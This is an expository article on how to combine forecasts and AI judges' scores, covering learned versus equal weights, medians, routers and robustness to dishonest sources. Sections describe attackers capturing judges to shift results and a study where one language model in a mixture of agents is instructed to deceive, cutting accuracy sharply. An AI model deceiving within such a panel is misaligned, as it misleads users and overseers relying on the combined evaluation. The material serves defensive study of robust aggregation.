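The correlation of 0.39 is the average Kohli measured among nine language models. Both rules perform worse at this correlation, but the frozen weights still perform better than the other rule because A is still the most accurate judge. A uniform rise in correlation therefore harms this panel much less than a decline in A's accuracy.

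Bias in one judge has the same effect as extra variance. If A becomes one point too generous, its mean squared error rises from 1 to 2, which is enough to make the two rules equally accurate. If all three judges became two points too generous, however, any weights that sum to one would give a result two points too high, so the choice of weights would not affect the bias.

A regression fitted with a constant term has one more parameter that can go out of date. If the constant subtracts half a point to correct for a generous panel and the panel then stops being generous, the results will be half a point too low.

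### Why negative weights are dangerous

Fitted weights are most fragile when some of them are negative. For example, if two unbiased sources have error variances of 1 and 4 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the optimal weights are 1.33 and −0.33. The combined error variance is then 0.80, compared with 1 for the first source alone and 2.05 for the equal-weight mean.

The negative weight cancels some of the error that the two sources share. With these numbers, e₂ is 1.6 times e₁ plus an unrelated part with variance 1.44. Subtracting a third of source 2 removes some of e₁ but adds a third of the unrelated part. The combined error is 0.8 times e₁ minus a third of the unrelated part, so its variance is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

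If the correlation falls to zero, there is no shared error left to cancel. The frozen weights still multiply source 1 by 4/3 and subtract a third of source 2, which now only adds noise. The error variance of the weighted estimate rises from 0.80 to 2.22, even though neither source has become less accurate on its own. The error variance of the equal-weight mean falls from 2.05 to 1.25 because independent errors partly average out.

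Even a moderate fall in the correlation ρ can make the frozen weights worse than source 1 alone. Their error variance is 20/9 − (16/9)ρ, which exceeds that of source 1 once ρ drops below about 0.69 and that of the equal-weight mean once ρ drops below 0.35. A designer who estimated a correlation of 0.8 from a few dozen cases could easily be wrong by 0.11, the distance to the first threshold, before any shift occurs.

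Negative weights also let the result fall outside the range of the reports, which non-negative weights that sum to one prevent. With weights of 1.33 and −0.33, reports of 6 and 9 combine to 5, which is lower than either. If source 1 becomes a point too generous and source 2 a point too strict, the result rises by 1.67 points, more than the bias in either source.

### Two years of COVID-19 forecasts

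The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had to choose between learned and equal weights while its sources kept changing. It collected forecasts for one to four weeks ahead from teams in universities, companies and government, starting with weekly COVID-19 deaths in April 2020 and adding reported cases in July 2020. The Hub combined the forecasts each week and gave the result to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which based its official forecasts on it.

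*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of combining forecasts from different teams. Each team submitted a set of quantiles for each state, such as the number of deaths it thought the true count had a 90 percent chance of staying below. The combined forecast took the mean or median of the teams' figures at each quantile. The researchers measured accuracy with the weighted interval score, which penalises the distance between each predicted quantile and the outcome, so lower scores are better.

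They tested two untrained methods, the equal-weight mean and median of all the teams' forecasts. The two trained methods were the weighted mean and median of forecasts from the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks. Each team's weight was proportional to exp(−θr), where r is its recent score relative to a naive forecast that repeats the latest count. Setting θ to zero gives equal weights. With θ at 5, a team with a relative score of 0.6 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a team that only matches the naive forecast.

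The researchers chose θ each week to suit the 12-week window, so the study tests whether a system that keeps relearning its weights can adapt to changes in its sources.

During the development phase, from late July 2020 to the end of April 2021, the trained methods beat the equal-weight median. The researchers then stopped changing their methods and evaluated them on new forecasts made from 3 May 2021 to 14 March 2022. The trained methods still had better average scores than the untrained ones for deaths, but worse scores for cases. On a scale measured in weekly cases per state, the trained mean's average score was about 2,005 points worse than the equal-weight median's, and the trained median's was about 2,387 points worse.

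Deaths and cases differed because of the teams forecasting them. A few teams, such as Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes, forecast deaths consistently well. The trained median gave them more weight and beat the equal-weight median in nearly every week. Reported cases rise before deaths do, which gave death forecasters an early signal that case forecasters lacked. Many of the case forecasters with the best recent records were only extending the latest trend.

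For many months the trained method also forecast cases well, thanks to a strong team, LNQ-ens1. When that team stopped contributing in June 2021, the trained method shifted the weight to Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only team to predict the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It then predicted continued growth as the wave subsided, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The trained method had raised Karlen-pypm's weight just as the team's performance fell. The same thing happened with another team, JHUAPL-Bucky, in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

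Ray and colleagues also calculated in hindsight which weights would have been best each week. These weights were only weakly correlated from one week to the next, so the past 12 weeks are a poor guide to the next four, however carefully one fits the weights. Changing the length of the window during development had brought no strong or consistent improvement.

The trained method had scored better on real forecasts for nine months before it failed for cases, and those scores gave no sign of the coming failure. The designers could have had some warning from how the forecasts worked, since a team that extends recent trends will score very well in the middle of a wave and fail at its peak. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the Hub's designers did keep the equal-weight median for cases and deaths during the first half of the evaluation.

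The trained methods did less well in a parallel evaluation of forecasts for European countries over the same period, where they were worse than the equal-weight median for both cases and deaths. This may have more to do with missing forecasts than with changes in accuracy. About half of the European teams covered only a few countries. When a team had no forecast for a country, the method set its weight to zero and scaled up the others, so many countries ended up with only a few of the ten selected teams. Ray and colleagues suspect that including every team, or fitting weights separately for groups of countries, would have helped, but they did not test this.

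The Hub changed its official method three times. In July 2020 it replaced the equal-weight mean with the equal-weight median, because a single extreme forecast could ruin the mean. These forecasts came from software errors, wrong assumptions or faulty data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's records showed a large spike in deaths that officials later redistributed over earlier weeks, and the teams' forecasts for the state differed by several orders of magnitude. In November 2021 the Hub adopted the trained weighted median for deaths, where that method had a long record of success.

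In January 2022, after testing several limits on past forecasts, the researchers limited any one team's weight in the trained forecasts to 0.3. For cases, limits near 0.2 or 0.3 had given much better scores than no limit, with most of the improvement coming from short periods around the peaks of waves. For deaths, a limit of 0.3 or more changed little, since the method rarely gave one team that much weight. A limit of 0.1, which gives ten teams equal weight, did not help for cases or deaths. The researchers chose the limit after seeing these results, so the improvement for cases is probably somewhat overstated.

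At the start of each new wave, at most two teams correctly predicted the exponential growth in cases. The equal-weight median of all the teams is little affected by such a small minority, and its case forecasts tended to be too low. It was still more accurate on average than the trained method, because the trained method made such large errors near the peaks.

### A learned panel of AI judges

AI judges can change in similar ways, and their designers usually have less chance to notice. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained models to combine the scores of ten judges, then tested how errors in the scores or the training data affected the models.

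Each judge was a language model instructed to score one quality of an answer, such as truthfulness or clarity, from 0 to 4. The target scores came from a larger language model, which rated each answer from 0 to 10 while playing one of 14 characters, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive. The data therefore contain no human ratings.

A small neural network reached an R² (the share of the variation in the target that the predictions explain) of 0.578 on 2,000 answers, with a fifth held back for testing. A generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve for each judge and adds up the results, did nearly as well at 0.575. The mean of the ten judges, rescaled to the target's range, reached 0.498.

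Much of the gain seems to come from learning the scale. Sprejer and colleagues also fitted a straight line from the simple baselines' scores to the target, and this reached 0.544. If that figure is for the ten-judge mean, as seems likely, a slope and a constant account for more than half of the improvement, and unequal weights and curves account for the rest.

To simulate biased annotators, they replaced a growing share of the characters in the training data with distorted versions. Random noise did little harm, and R² stayed above 0.50 with 30 percent of the characters affected. Consistent bias of up to two points, and especially a tendency to squeeze all scores into the range from 2 to 8, did much more harm. With half of the characters affected, R² fell below 0.40. The plain mean uses no training labels and would have kept its R² of 0.498, so the learned rule did worse at that level of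 contamination.

R² may overstate this damage for some purposes. A model trained on squeezed labels makes squeezed predictions, which lower R² even if the answers are still in the right order. A developer who only needs to know which of two answers is better might lose little, but the experiment did not measure ranking accuracy.

In a further test, they distorted the judges' scores without changing the order in which each judge ranked the answers. The distortions made judges too harsh, too generous or too reluctant to give extreme scores, or shifted their scores up or down. The R² of the plain mean dropped by as much as 40 percent, while the learned models stayed fairly stable.

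This is evidence that learned weights survive a change in how sources use the scale only if the researchers did not refit the models to the distorted scores. They do not say whether they did. They attribute the stability to learned models estimating a calibration for each judge "during training", which lets the models compensate for distortions. That explanation requires the training data to contain the distorted scores.

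If every judge's score rises by 0.4 points, the rescaled mean rises by a full point, because converting from a four-point to a ten-point range multiplies scores by 2.5. A frozen regression's output rises by 0.4 times the sum of its coefficients, and the regression has no mechanism for detecting that the judges have changed. Refitting the regression lowers its constant and cancels the shift exactly. Refitting a straight line applied to the plain mean would also cancel it exactly.

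In an earlier blog post, Faustino, a member of the team, wrote that he expected a model trained with badly instructed judges and correct target scores to learn to treat a bad judge's high score as a low one. He also noted that any change to the set of judges would require retraining.

That the model was refitted is still an inference. When judges are noisy, a regression usually has smaller coefficients than the 2.5 of the rescaled mean, so even a frozen model might lose less performance than the mean does. The safest reading is that a learned combination can recover from distorted judges if someone collects new trusted answers and refits it. The experiment does not establish that frozen weights would still perform well.

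### Weights that depend on the case

If a source is good at some types of case and poor at others, a designer can let the weights vary with the case. A *gate* is a learned function that takes features of a case and returns weights for it. FFORMA, the runner-up in the M4 forecasting competition, worked this way.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) applies the idea to AI judges. For each judge, task and quality being graded, its system learns from human scores to estimate the probability that the judge will be reliable on a new answer. A judge counts as reliable if its score falls within a set distance of the human expert's, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated probabilities can determine how much weight each judge gets.

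A gate that recognises the types of case can fully solve the problem of a changing mix. In the last row of the table, a third of the cases are legal drafts on which all three judges have a variance of 4. A gate would use the old weights for short answers, with an error of 0.67, and equal weights for drafts, with an error of 1.33. Its average error would be 0.89, compared with 1.11 for frozen or equal weights and 1.00 for the best single set of weights.

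A gate doesn't help when a source changes. If the company behind judge A releases a worse version, the gate will keep predicting the reliability of the old one. A gate also has more to estimate than a single set of weights, so it needs enough past cases of each type. Ray and colleagues see promise in letting epidemic forecasters' weights depend on the recent trend in cases, so that a team gains weight in phases like those where it has done well. They add that similar work on influenza had several years of data to learn from.

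The hardest test for a gate is a type of case absent from its training data. Most of the recent evidence comes from *model routing*, in which a learned router reads a prompt and sends it to one of several language models. For each prompt, the chosen model gets a weight of one and the others get zero. The usual baseline is sending every prompt to the same model.

### Routers on unfamiliar tasks

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested routers on two large collections of prompts, RouterBench and SPROUT, each containing six or seven families of tasks, such as school mathematics or multiple-choice exams. They left out one family at a time, trained the routers on the rest and tested them on the missing family. A router's score was the quality of the chosen model's answers minus a penalty for their cost, averaged over 13 penalty levels.

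One common router finds the 100 training prompts closest in meaning to each new prompt and picks the model that did best on them. On unfamiliar families, it scored slightly lower than the single model that did best on the training data (0.6615 versus 0.6618 on RouterBench, and 0.7529 versus 0.7575 on SPROUT).

This happens because of which prompts the router treats as similar. When training includes every family, more than 95 percent of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours come from its own family, so the router has directly relevant evidence. When that family is removed, most of the neighbours come from one other family that resembles it in topic or format. That other family was rarely the one whose results best predicted which model to use.

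The same router did much better when Torti and colleagues represented each prompt by the internal state of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it finished reading the prompt. On RouterBench, the share of neighbours with the same answer format as the prompt, multiple choice or free text, rose from 76 to nearly 100 percent. The router's scores rose to 0.7007 and 0.7731, above the best single model on both collections. Restricting the original router to neighbours with the same answer format recovered most of this gain on RouterBench but much less on SPROUT, so format is only part of the explanation.

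These gains came from saving money. When the penalty for cost was zero, no router in the study beat the best single model on unfamiliar families. To beat that model, a router must identify the prompts on which it fails and a weaker model succeeds, which is harder than identifying prompts easy enough for a cheap model.

In other studies, routers also lose accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, but the size of the loss varies widely. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested three routers on tasks absent from their training. Two existing routers did far worse than always using the largest model, and on one task, HpQA, both did worse than always using the smallest. The paper's own router narrowly beat the largest model, which is much more expensive to run. The table lists these results alongside those of Torti and colleagues.

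| Study and test | Router | Router's score | One model for every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torti and colleagues, RouterBench | Similar meaning | 0.6615 | 0.6618 |
| Torti and colleagues, RouterBench | Similar internal state | 0.7007 | 0.6618 |
| Torti and colleagues, SPROUT | Similar meaning | 0.7529 | 0.7575 |
| Torti and colleagues, SPROUT | Similar internal state | 0.7731 | 0.7575 |
| *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, three unseen tasks | RouterDC | 44.55 | 64.50 |
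| *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, three unseen tasks | GraphRouter | 52.45 | 64.50 |
| *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, three unseen tasks | The paper's own, BARP | 66.08 | 64.50 |

The loss depends on how unfamiliar the new task is. *LLM Router* (2026) trained six routers on science, technology and mathematics questions and tested them on humanities and social science questions from the same exam collection. They were 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points less accurate than versions trained on the full range of questions. GraphRouter lost the most, falling from 91.3 to 85.6 percent and from first place to fourth. Some of the loss may be due to having less training data rather than to the change of subject.

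A harder test excluded all questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, from the training data. The accuracy of the paper's own router on those questions fell by 11.4 points, compared with only 0.7 points in the move from sciences to humanities. *SeLMRoute* (2026) also found lower accuracy for every way of representing prompts when a dataset was missing from training, and it describes losing a whole domain as harder still.

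The single model used as the benchmark in these comparisons has to be chosen from past data, unlike the equal-weight mean, and that choice can also go wrong under a shift. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured this with published results for 44 language models on 393 harmful requests. They chose the model with the fewest harmful answers on some categories of request, tested it on other categories, and compared it with the model that turned out to be safest on those.

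When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that every category could appear in both parts, the model that looked safest in training gave harmful answers only 0.3 to 3 percentage points more often than the best choice in hindsight, depending on how many models were available. When they held out whole categories, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.3 points. With all 44 models available, the model chosen in training gave harmful answers to 11.3 percent of the new requests, although every group of new requests had at least one model that gave none. They also trained a router on the same data. It did slightly better on average than the chosen model, but in 82 to 91 percent of their tests it sent every new request to that same model, so little of what it had learned about individual requests carried over.

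## How far a dishonest source can move the result

Unlike a source that changes by accident, a dishonest source can choose when it errs and in which direction. If the weights are frozen, a lie changes only the report. In a weighted mean, a source that shifts its report by b then moves the result by its weight times b. If several sources each shift their reports by b, the result moves by b times the sum of their weights.

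| Captured judges | Shift under learned weights | Shift under equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2b/3 | b/3 |
| B | b/6 | b/3 |
| A and B | 5b/6 | 2b/3 |
| B and C | b/3 | 2b/3 |

Learned weights double the damage if an attacker controls source A and halve it if the attacker controls B or C. Negative weights are even worse because they can leave another source with a weight above one, which amplifies any false value it reports.

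A constant lie of one point by A cancels the accuracy advantage of the learned weights, just as an accidental bias of that size does. If A lies by b points on only a fraction p of the answers, the two rules are equally accurate when pb² = 1. A lie of five points therefore cancels the advantage if A tells it on one answer in 25. A designer who checked 25 answers by hand would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no lie.

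If the attacker is equally likely to capture any of the three judges, the average squared shift is b² divided by the product of the number of sources and the effective number of sources. This is b²/6 for the learned weights and b²/9 for equal weights. The learned weights remain more accurate overall until the lie exceeds about 2.4 points. But an attacker who knows the weights will target A, unless A is much harder to capture.

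### Bounded and unbounded reports

The mean has no protection against unbounded reports. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, prove this for panels of AI judges with a contamination model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. In this model, judge i gives an honest, unbiased report with probability 1 − αᵢ. With probability αᵢ its report comes from some other distribution, which can be anything at all. If the corrupted reports average μᵢ and the truth is y, the equal-weight mean of N judges has an average error of

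(1/N) × [α₁(μ₁ − y) + … + α_N(μ_N − y)].

If any αᵢ is above zero, an attacker can make this error arbitrarily large by moving μᵢ further away. Adding judges does not prevent this, because the attacker can multiply the lie by N. The same formula holds for learned weights, with wᵢ in place of 1/N.

A bounded scale limits how far a dishonest source can move the result, provided that the system rejects or clips reports outside the scale. If A would honestly score an answer 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, A can dishonestly raise the learned result by at most 2 points or lower it by at most 4.67. Under equal weights the limits are 1 and 2.33. An attacker who wants one answer to beat another of the same quality can score the first 10 and the second 0, which opens a gap of up to 6.67 points under the learned weights and 3.33 under equal weights. On a bounded scale, a larger equal-weight panel does limit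 a dishonest judge's influence, since each judge's share of the result shrinks as the panel grows.

Even limiting sources to a yes-or-no vote offers little protection if one source's weight is large enough. In the earlier example of log-odds weights, whoever controls the judge with 90 percent accuracy decides the vote.

### Medians and weighted medians

Making an extreme report more extreme does not change the median, and the same is true of the weighted median, which allows sources to have unequal weights. The weighted median is the report at which the running total of weights, added from the lowest report upwards, first reaches half of the total weight. If honest sources hold more than half of the weight, the result lies between the lowest and highest honest reports, whatever the other sources claim. This guarantee fails once dishonest sources hold half of the weight, and with more than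 half they can set the result to any number they agree on.

Judge A holds two thirds of the weight, so the weighted median of the three judges' reports is always A's, even when everyone is honest. With a plain median, one dishonest judge can't move the result outside the range of the other two reports.

The table gives the mean squared error of four rules when the honest sources' errors are independent and normally distributed. The dishonest sources all push the result in the same direction and can misreport by any amount.

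| Rule | No liar | A lies | B lies | B and C lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, learned weights | 0.67 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |
| Mean, equal weights | 1.00 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |
| Median, learned weights | 1.00 | unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median, equal weights | 1.13 | 4.00 | 2.50 | unlimited |

B and C can defeat the plain median by colluding, but they cannot move the weighted median, which depends entirely on A. The choice between the two medians, like the choice between the two means, depends on whether the designer trusts the right judge.

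The plain median also protects less against a single liar than its breakdown point suggests. If A always reports a very high score, the median becomes the higher of B's and C's scores, and its mean squared error is 4, the same as relying on B alone. The equal-weight mean is more accurate than the median until A's lie reaches about five points, which is half of a ten-point scale. On a short scale, a lie may therefore never be large enough to make the median the better choice.

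### The geometric median

Judges often score several attributes of an answer at once, such as accuracy and clarity, so that each report is a point in a space with several dimensions. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each attribute separately. The *geometric median* is the single point z with the smallest total distance to all the reports:

minimise ‖z − y₁‖ + ‖z − y₂‖ + … + ‖z − y_N‖,

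where ‖·‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. Squaring the distances would give the mean instead. Because the distances are not squared, a remote report pulls on the result no harder than a nearby one. With only one attribute, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

The geometric median generally has no closed formula, but Weiszfeld's 1937 algorithm finds it by repeated averaging. The algorithm starts with the mean as its estimate. It then weights each report by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, takes the weighted average as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops moving.

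Suppose two judges score an answer (8, 7) and (7, 8) for accuracy and clarity, and a third malfunctions and reports (0, 0). The mean is (5, 5). Weiszfeld's algorithm, which computes the geometric median, moves both coordinates of the estimate to 5.98 after one round and 6.61 after two, and they converge to 7.21. The malfunctioning judge then has only about 4 percent of the weight. The coordinate-wise median would be (7, 7). The geometric median is still a fixed rule, because Weiszfeld's weights depend only on the reports on the current answer and are not fitted to past data.

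A trimmed mean can also resist outliers, but someone has to decide how many reports to discard, and a poor choice either lets some lies through or wastes honest reports. Acharya and colleagues simulated panels of increasing size in which 30 percent of the judges were corrupt. A trimmed mean that discarded only half that share levelled off at a higher error than the geometric median, which doesn't require anyone to choose how many reports to discard.

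The central guarantee for the geometric median is purely geometric. If all but a fraction α of the reports lie within a distance r of the truth, and α is below one half, then the geometric median lies within

r(1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

of the truth, wherever the other reports are. The multiplier on r is 1.15 when a third of the reports are corrupt and 1.34 at 40 percent, but it reaches 3.6 at 49 percent and grows without limit as α approaches one half. Adding judges doesn't make this bound any smaller, because r depends on how accurate the honest judges are individually. Acharya and colleagues also prove that if α stays the same, no rule of any kind can bring the worst-case error down to zero by adding judges.

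Learned weights can undo this protection. A weighted geometric median minimizes the sum of the distances to the reports, each multiplied by its source's weight. If A has weight 2/3 and B and C have 1/6 each, the median equals A's report in any number of dimensions, because moving the estimate a distance t away from A's report adds 2t/3 to the sum, while getting closer to B and C reduces it by at most t/3.

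### The RoPoLL experiments

RoPoLL, short for "robust panel of LLM judges", replaces the mean of a panel's scores with their geometric median. Acharya and colleagues tested it with 13 openly available models, from 4 billion to 675 billion parameters (a rough measure of size), and formed four panels of three from the smaller ones. The models scored answers from three benchmarks:

- HelpSteer 2, with 1,000 answers that human raters had scored from 0 to 4 on five attributes.
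- HelpSteer 3, with 100 pairs of answers and a human preference for each pair, expressed as a number from −4 to 4.
- UltraFeedback, with 1,000 answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 5 on four attributes.

The researchers then replaced between 0 and 50 percent of the individual scores with scores corrupted in one of four ways. They measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE) against the reference scores.

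| Corruption | What the corrupted judge reports | RMSE of the mean and the geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 on every attribute | Within 0.3 of each other |
| Inversion | The true scores mirrored, so that a 1 becomes a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 | Within 0.3 of each other |
| Random extremes | The lowest or highest score on each attribute, chosen at random | 1.45 and 1.18 (38-billion panel, HelpSteer 2, 30 percent corrupted) |
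| Far outliers | The true scores plus 10, plus noise with very heavy tails | 4,951 and 9.2 (89-billion panel, HelpSteer 2, 40 percent corrupted) |

The very large gain for far outliers has little practical value. The noise follows a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite variance, so the mean's RMSE depends mostly on the few largest draws and would vary greatly between runs. The outliers also lie far outside the scoring scale, so a system could clip them before combining the scores. In the HelpSteer 2 data, the judges' own scores were never more than one point outside the 0–4 scale.

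The geometric median also did badly here, with an RMSE of 9.2, more than twice the length of the scale. When 40 percent of scores are corrupted independently, at least two of the three judges' scores are corrupted on 35 percent of the answers, and the geometric median of three scores cannot withstand that many corruptions. Its error was far smaller than the mean's, but both errors were too large for the results to be usable.

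The 19 percent reduction for random extremes is more useful evidence, because these scores stay within the scale and clipping would not remove them. The researchers point out that the panel, with 38 billion parameters, beat the largest single judge, a 675-billion-parameter model with an RMSE of 1.55 under the same corruption. The panel's plain mean also beat that judge, so part of the advantage comes from having three judges. The geometric median accounts for 0.27 of the 0.37 difference in RMSE. In the abstract on the conference listing, Acharya and colleagues claim a reduction of one to three orders of magnitude for this type of corruption too, but their own figures contradict this.

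Why did the geometric median gain so little when the corrupted judges reported zeros or inverted scores? In both cases, all the judges that fail on an answer report the same wrong scores. Take three otherwise perfect judges who each fail independently with probability r, and let L be the distance between the truth and the wrong report. The mean squared errors are

mean: L²(r + 2r²)/3

median: L²(3r² − 2r³).

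The median has a smaller error than the mean only when r is below 1/6. Above that, two judges fail together often enough to make the median worse. When they do, the median equals their shared answer, while the mean moves only two thirds of the way towards it. The same formula holds for the geometric median. When failures scatter, as with random extremes, the errors of two failed judges point in different directions, and the honest judge can still keep the result near the truth. The coordinate-wise median did worse than the geometric median on random extremes, probably because two failed judges often agree on a particular attribute even when their overall reports are far apart.

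With no corruption added, the geometric median's RMSE was typically about 1 percent higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4 percent higher. Whether the median is worth this extra error depends on how real judges fail. The study's best evidence is on formatting errors, because the software records a zero on every attribute when it cannot read a judge's output. On average, the 13 judges produced unreadable output for 0.6 percent of HelpSteer 2 answers and 3.4 percent of HelpSteer 3 answers. According to the formula, the median is the better choice at these rates, although a system that discarded unreadable outputs would not need it.

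In a control experiment, the researchers replaced some scores with the true scores plus unbiased noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. All three rules became more accurate as the share of replaced scores rose, evidently because the replacements were more accurate than the judges' real scores. The mean was slightly more accurate than the other two rules. The control confirms that the geometric median's advantage depends on biased errors. It doesn't show that biased failures are common in real panels, because the researchers chose the failures in the other tests themselves.

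Acharya and colleagues compared rules that treat every judge equally and are not fitted to data, so the study does not test learned weights. It does show that being fixed does not make a rule robust, since the equal-weight mean is as fixed as the median but less robust.

### Judges that fail together

A median protects a panel only if most of the reports on a given answer are honest. If each of three judges fails independently on 10 percent of answers, two or more fail together on 2.8 percent. If the judges always failed on the same answers, that figure would be 10 percent, and no way of combining their reports would help on those answers. Acharya and colleagues corrupted the scores one at a time, so their tests don't cover judges failing together.

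The average correlation between two real judges' scores was 0.49 on each HelpSteer benchmark and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. Judges also tended to come close to the reference scores on the same answers, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.53. By Kish's measure, three judges with correlations in that range are worth about 1.5 independent ones.

Acharya and colleagues extend their error bound to correlated judges, but the extension gives no assurance when the correlation is high. The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(β²m), where m is the effective number of judges by Kish's measure and β is a safety margin that must be below one half. This minimum is positive only if m is greater than 1/β², which is always more than 4. With a correlation of 0.5, m stays below 2 however many judges there are.

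The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee is empty for their panels of three. They suggest it would become useful for 10 to 30 judges with a correlation of 0.2 and a margin of 0.2, but this is wrong because m would have to exceed 25 and cannot exceed 5. Even for three independent judges, their original bound holds with a guaranteed probability of at most 31 percent. The geometric guarantee remains true in all these cases, but the designer has no assurance that enough judges will be close to the truth.

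### Networks that combine several inputs

In a weighted mean, a designer can tell from a source's weight how far that source can move the result. A neural network that combines sources has no single weight that shows this, because the influence of each input depends on its current value and on all the other inputs. An input that has little effect in ordinary cases may control the output in unusual ones, and an attacker can search for those cases.

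Researchers studied this problem in systems that combine different kinds of input, such as images and sound, before language models were used to combine sources. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) tested three-input networks on recognising actions in kitchen videos, detecting objects in driving scenes and judging the sentiment of recorded speech. Standard networks were vulnerable to a worst-case change in any one input, even with the other two intact.

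The proposed defence uses consistency among the inputs. If two agree and the third does not fit, the network can learn to rely less on the third. The paper reports that this improved robustness without lowering accuracy on clean data. Like a median, the defence depends on the honest inputs outnumbering the corrupted one, but the network has to learn from examples what counts as a mismatch between, say, a picture and a sound.

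### A deceptive member in a mixture of language models

More recent systems use a language model to combine answers. In a *mixture of agents*, several models answer a question, and a second layer of models reads those answers and writes improved ones. A final model, the aggregator, combines these into the result. The aggregator has no explicit weights for the other models. How much each answer influences the result depends on the aggregator's training and on how persuasive the answer is.

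Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested what happens when some of these models deliberately mislead. Their mixture had three models in each of the first two layers, plus the aggregator. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open-ended questions, the score is the share of answers that an automated judge prefers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. Llama 3.1 70B scored 38.1 percent by itself and 49.2 percent as the aggregator of an honest mixture. When the researchers instructed one second-layer model to deceive, the score fell to 37.9 percent, slightly below what Llama scored by itself.

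The deceiver in that test was Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the mixture. Switching it from honest to deceptive lowered the score by 11.3 points, compared with 7.0 points for an 8-billion-parameter model in the same position and 4.5 for a mid-sized one. This roughly matches the example of judge A, where the most capable member does the most damage when it turns deceptive. But here the member's influence comes from its skill at arguing, not from a larger weight assigned by a designer.

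In another test, the mixture answered 500 difficult multiple-choice questions about long passages from a dataset called QuALITY. The aggregator could not see the passage and had to rely on the other models' arguments. The damage from one deceptive second-layer model varied widely with the conditions:

| Conditions | Aggregator | All honest | One deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage split among the models | Mixtral 8x22B | 92.8% | 44.3% |
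| Every model sees the whole passage | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 71.8% |
| Every model sees the whole passage | Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| Every model sees the whole passage | Llama 3.1 405B | 99.0% | 91.8% |

The fall to 44.3 percent is the worst case that Wolf and colleagues found. It required a weaker aggregator, a split passage and a deceptive model that ignored the first layer's answers. A larger aggregator helped on these questions but not on AlpacaEval, where one deceptive model lowered the score by about the same amount at every aggregator size.

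The researchers gave every honest model the correct answer and asked it to argue for that answer without stating it. If the second-layer models had voted, the two honest ones would have outvoted the dishonest one every time. The learned aggregator was therefore more fragile than a majority vote in this test, even at its best. However, the setup favours voting, because real panel members don't know the answer in advance. An aggregator that can weigh arguments may also be able to side with a well-informed minority.

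A deceptive model was also far worse for accuracy than a missing one. In the split-passage test, removing the deceptive model raised accuracy by 15 to 45 points, even though its part of the passage was lost too. The effect also depended on which layer the deceptive models were in. With three in the first layer, accuracy fell to 23.2 percent, because the honest second-layer models accepted the false arguments and passed them on. With three in the second layer, accuracy fell only to 64.2 percent, as long as those models read the honest answers from the first layer, which apparently made them less effective at deceiving.

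The most successful defence on QuALITY sorted the second layer's three answers into two groups by similarity of meaning, discarded the smaller group and passed the rest to the aggregator. It needed no record of which sources had been reliable. Worst-case accuracy rose from 44 to 82 percent, and the AlpacaEval score returned to 50.2 percent, slightly above the honest mixture's. Because the filter applies a majority rule before the learned aggregator, it has the same limitation as the median. If two of the three answers came from deceivers making the same false argument, the filter would probably discard the honest one.

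## Weights learned from agreement among the sources

The filter that restored the performance of the mixture of agents kept the answers that resembled one another. Many learned weighting schemes apply the same idea over a series of cases, giving more weight to sources that usually agree with the others. These schemes don't need known correct answers, but they work only if agreement is a sign of accuracy.

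### How agreement can reveal accuracy

Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Each judge is right at a fixed rate, and the judges err independently. Write judge i's accuracy as pᵢ and its edge over chance as eᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate aᵢⱼ satisfies

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = eᵢeⱼ.

Three pairs of judges give three equations for the three unknown edges. If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of the questions, 1 and 3 on 58 percent, and 2 and 3 on 56 percent, the products of their edges are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives e₁² = 0.64. Judge 1's edge is therefore 0.8, which means it is right 90 percent of the time. The same steps give 80 percent for judge 2 and 60 percent for judge 3, and none of this requires knowing the correct answers.

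However, edges of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.2 would produce the same agreement rates, so agreement alone cannot distinguish a panel whose judges are right 90, 80 and 60 percent of the time from one whose judges are right 10, 20 and 40 percent of the time. Choosing between them requires assuming that the panel as a whole does better than chance. The calculation also requires the errors to be independent given the truth, meaning that once the correct answer is known, one judge's mistake gives no information about another's.

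Dawid and Skene's method makes the same two assumptions but can handle more categories and different types of error. It alternates between guessing the answers and estimating each source's errors:

1. Guess the answer to each case, usually from the share of votes for each category.
2. Treat these guesses as true and build an error table for each source, which records how often it reports each category when the true answer is any given category.
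3. Use the tables to recompute the probability of each possible answer. Sources with few errors now have more influence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

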